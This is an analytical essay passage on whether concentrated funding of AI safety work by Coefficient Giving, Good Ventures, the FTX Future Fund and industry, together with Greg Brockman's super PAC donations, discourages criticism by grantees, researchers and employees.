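Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists funders who gave a total of about $554 million to AI safety in 2025. About $400 million of that, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving. For 2026, the digest forecasts about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of $1.8 billion, or 56%. These figures are best guesses and include some double counting, because some funders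 give to each other.

Suppose a nonprofit would have to close if it lost more than 40% of its income. It wants to publish a report that has a 10% chance of offending any given funder so much that the funder withdraws. If one funder supplies 72% of its income, the report has a 10% chance of closing the nonprofit. If five funders supply 20% each and decide independently, at least three would have to withdraw to close it, and the chance of that is under 1%. But if the five talk to each other and always withdraw together, the risk is 10% again.

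New funders may also give nonprofits new reasons to be cautious. The digest forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on AI resilience. The prospect of this funding may not make nonprofits feel much freer to criticise OpenAI.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, called its own and Good Ventures' share of the field's philanthropy "concentrated" and said it hoped other donors would join and correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any single source. One possible reason is fear of offending Good Ventures. The essay gives another reason, that a policy group has more influence if its donors suit its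 audience. European officials, for instance, may listen more readily to a group with European donors.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. This makes grantees less dependent on Moskovitz, but perhaps no less dependent on Coefficient Giving's staff, who also advise the other donors.

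### Moskovitz and the limits of his support

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy gave research on whether digital minds could matter morally as an example of work that Good Ventures didn't plan to fund, but the announcement didn't include a full list, so many grantees had to work out for themselves which subjects had become unwelcome.

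Moskovitz explained himself in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement many of his grantees belong to. He wrote that he had deferred to others for a long time, but that every area he funded took energy, and areas he lacked conviction in took more. He no longer wanted to see someone he loathed on a public stage and discover that he had "paid for the platform". He also worried about retaliation for his political work in the United States.

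Moskovitz's main opponent in the discussion was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Moskovitz replied to him, accepting that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. This admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was trusting Habryka's impression over his own. They also seem to have been discussing Open Philanthropy's staff rather than its grantees, but the staff choose which projects to recommend, so their caution affects applicants.

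In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka described how this might work. He believed Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. He claimed that after that, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. One of the hosts called the episode "pretty one sided", and Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest.

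If Habryka is right, caution can build up at each step. Suppose Moskovitz would fund eight out of ten unusual projects. Staff who can't easily ask him would recommend only the five they are sure about, and applicants who have heard that the foundation is nervous would propose only three of those. Five projects he would have funded would never reach him, even though nobody had rejected them.

Grantees also have to guess at a funder's motives. A commenter on the podcast, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz had withdrawn from some groups mainly because he found certain views immoral, and less to protect his reputation. A grantee who accepts this explanation need only avoid those views, but one who accepts Habryka's might avoid anything a journalist could make look strange, including much research on advanced AI.

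### Grants to critics

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handles AI governance and policy, answered some of the criticism on a forum, in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, seemed to think that people in effective altruism soften their warnings about superintelligence to suit polite company. Muehlhauser replied that he used milder wording mostly because he was less confident about the effects of future technology. He thought people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental questions, and that staff at its grantees criticised AI companies too rarely.

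Muehlhauser posted a list of examples from the foundation's staff and grantees to show that such criticism was common. He later withdrew the entries for two journalists, whose publication the foundation had never funded. The list is good evidence that taking Open Philanthropy's money doesn't stop people from criticising labs, but it can't show how many others held back. Criticising a lab is also safer than criticising the person who funds one's work. Someone replying to Muehlhauser guessed that Open Philanthropy would happily work with its critics, but that publicly criticising Moskovitz could well affect whether Good Ventures approved a grant.

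Habryka's experience is the best evidence against that guess. In 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a fund that expects to give away $20 million that year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Moskovitz among its first donors. Habryka had said publicly that Moskovitz's giving was on the whole harmful to the world, so criticizing Moskovitz evidently doesn't rule out getting money from him. But Habryka was well known and had other backers. A junior researcher applying for her first grant may doubt that Moskovitz would be as tolerant of criticism from her.

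Conservative groups faced a more definite limit. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy". He didn't think this should change what anyone did, because other donors had millions of dollars available and his team had found few promising projects in years of searching. His critic replied that the foundation's own choices had left it out of touch with people who could do such work.

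There would be few conservative projects whether few people wanted to start one or many had been put off. Good Ventures said in October 2025 that it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. If good proposals then arrived quickly, that would suggest people had been holding back.

### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly gained another very large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees for the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" many of them were in.

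Two months later, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people in the movement were suppressing valid criticism because they were afraid of losing funders' support. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the post compares the outcomes of speaking and staying silent and concludes that silence harms the community. Even if it does, that may not give anyone a reason to speak, because a critic risks her own grant while everyone shares the benefit of what she says. Players in the public goods games face a similar choice, and each would rather keep her tokens.

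Whether money kept people quiet about Bankman-Fried is less clear. According to another Longterm Wiki summary, of a forum discussion about a *Time* article, people repeatedly warned leaders of the movement in 2018 and 2019 that he was dishonest and refused to follow standard business practices. The warnings were private, and the leaders went on working with him. They came years before the Future Fund existed, so fear of losing its grants can't explain the leaders' first reaction. The leaders may have hoped for his future donations, or taken the complaints for an ordinary quarrel between business partners.

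By 2022, anyone who repeated the warnings in public would have been attacking Bankman-Fried, who paid for many of their colleagues' jobs. That could explain why outsiders heard so little. But most grantees had never worked with him and probably had no doubts to suppress. After he was disgraced, people may also have exaggerated the doubts they remembered having, as Kuran expected of people looking back on a revolution. Even *We need an independent investigation*, which criticised how the movement's leaders had handled the affair, called it "incredibly unlikely" that any of them had known about the fraud.

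### Company money and research

Researchers have better data on company money than on philanthropy. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers mentioned such a tie anywhere.

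Papers with ties to social media companies were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. A social media company would presumably prefer scientists to study its users' mistakes rather than its algorithms, so the pattern could mean that money influenced research. It could also mean that companies picked scientists who already studied users, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that funding redirected anyone. They also found that 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, which suggests that companies chose a few researchers and stayed with them.

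Funding can shift what a field publishes even if no scientist changes what they study. Suppose five researchers study users and five study platforms, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then gives money and data to the five who study users, and they each begin publishing two papers a year. Two thirds of the field's papers are now about users, up from half. An official who reads the journals gets much the same picture whether the company influenced researchers or only selected which ones to support.

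The evidence on AI research is weaker. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. Of the citations in company-funded papers, 77% went to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. But these seem to be the ten fields that company-funded papers cite most, which would make those papers look narrower than they are.

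Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. But papers with other funding or none were even more insular by the same measure. Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine whether the papers' conclusions suited the companies. The difference they found in citation habits could easily come from companies funding the work on language and images that their products need.

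Researchers without company ties are hard to find for comparison. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a large majority of the computer science faculty examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. It also notes that an article on AI policy didn't disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to for-profit companies. A better test would follow the same researchers before and after their first company grant, as Babenko and colleagues followed employees through a change of chief executive. If the researchers' topics and conclusions stayed the same, the companies had probably chosen people who already suited them.

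### Greg Brockman's political donations

Employees of large American companies tend to donate to the politicians their chief executive supports. At OpenAI, some staff instead campaigned against a donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman.

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). This spending could affect what politicians say as well as who wins, because a candidate who sees the group attack someone else may decide to keep quiet about AI.

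OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife were supposed to give the political group another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity. In May he said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a blog post in which the company said that no outside political group spoke for it.

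Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much the group had distracted them. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the news came out only when *The New York Times* reported it on September 30.

Brockman told staff about his reversal in June, before the July letter on pacing AI and well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so that autumn's protests didn't cause it. Some OpenAI staff also promised a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, over $200,000 between them, but Stan dates those pledges to July, so they can't have changed Brockman's mind either. They came to less than 1% of what he had given.

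The employees' earlier complaints probably influenced Brockman, since he said when he announced the decision that he regretted that they had been distracted. The Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. But Leading the Future had told *The New York Times* in February that it expected the money by the end of March. Brockman was therefore already late when he wrote to staff, and he may have been hesitating because of how the group was spending the first $25 million. In his message, he also left himself free to donate later and didn't say he had changed his mind about regulation.

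A nonprofit that was funded by Moskovitz and disliked his political donations would have had much less bargaining power than OpenAI's researchers. Brockman needed the researchers to concentrate on their work and stay at the company, whereas a philanthropist who loses a grantee can usually find another.

His retreat may have encouraged other OpenAI employees to speak up, because they learned in June that complaining could work. People outside the company learned this on September 30, a day before OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The retreat probably had less effect on politicians, since Leading the Future had also received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

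### What investors reward

Investors disagree about regulation, as Andreessen Horowitz's donation shows. The OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. The investor may have cared about safety only because scarce employees demand it. In that case, the pressure began with staff, and investors just gave executives another reason to listen to them.

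If shareholders complained about a delayed launch, an executive could still answer that rushing it would make the company's best people leave.

This remark came from one anonymous investor, who spent nothing to make it, while Andreessen Horowitz spent $50 million on the other side. We can't tell from either what investors in general reward. If a lab's shares traded publicly, their price on the day it delayed a model for safety would be better evidence, although the price might also fall because investors suspected the model didn't work.
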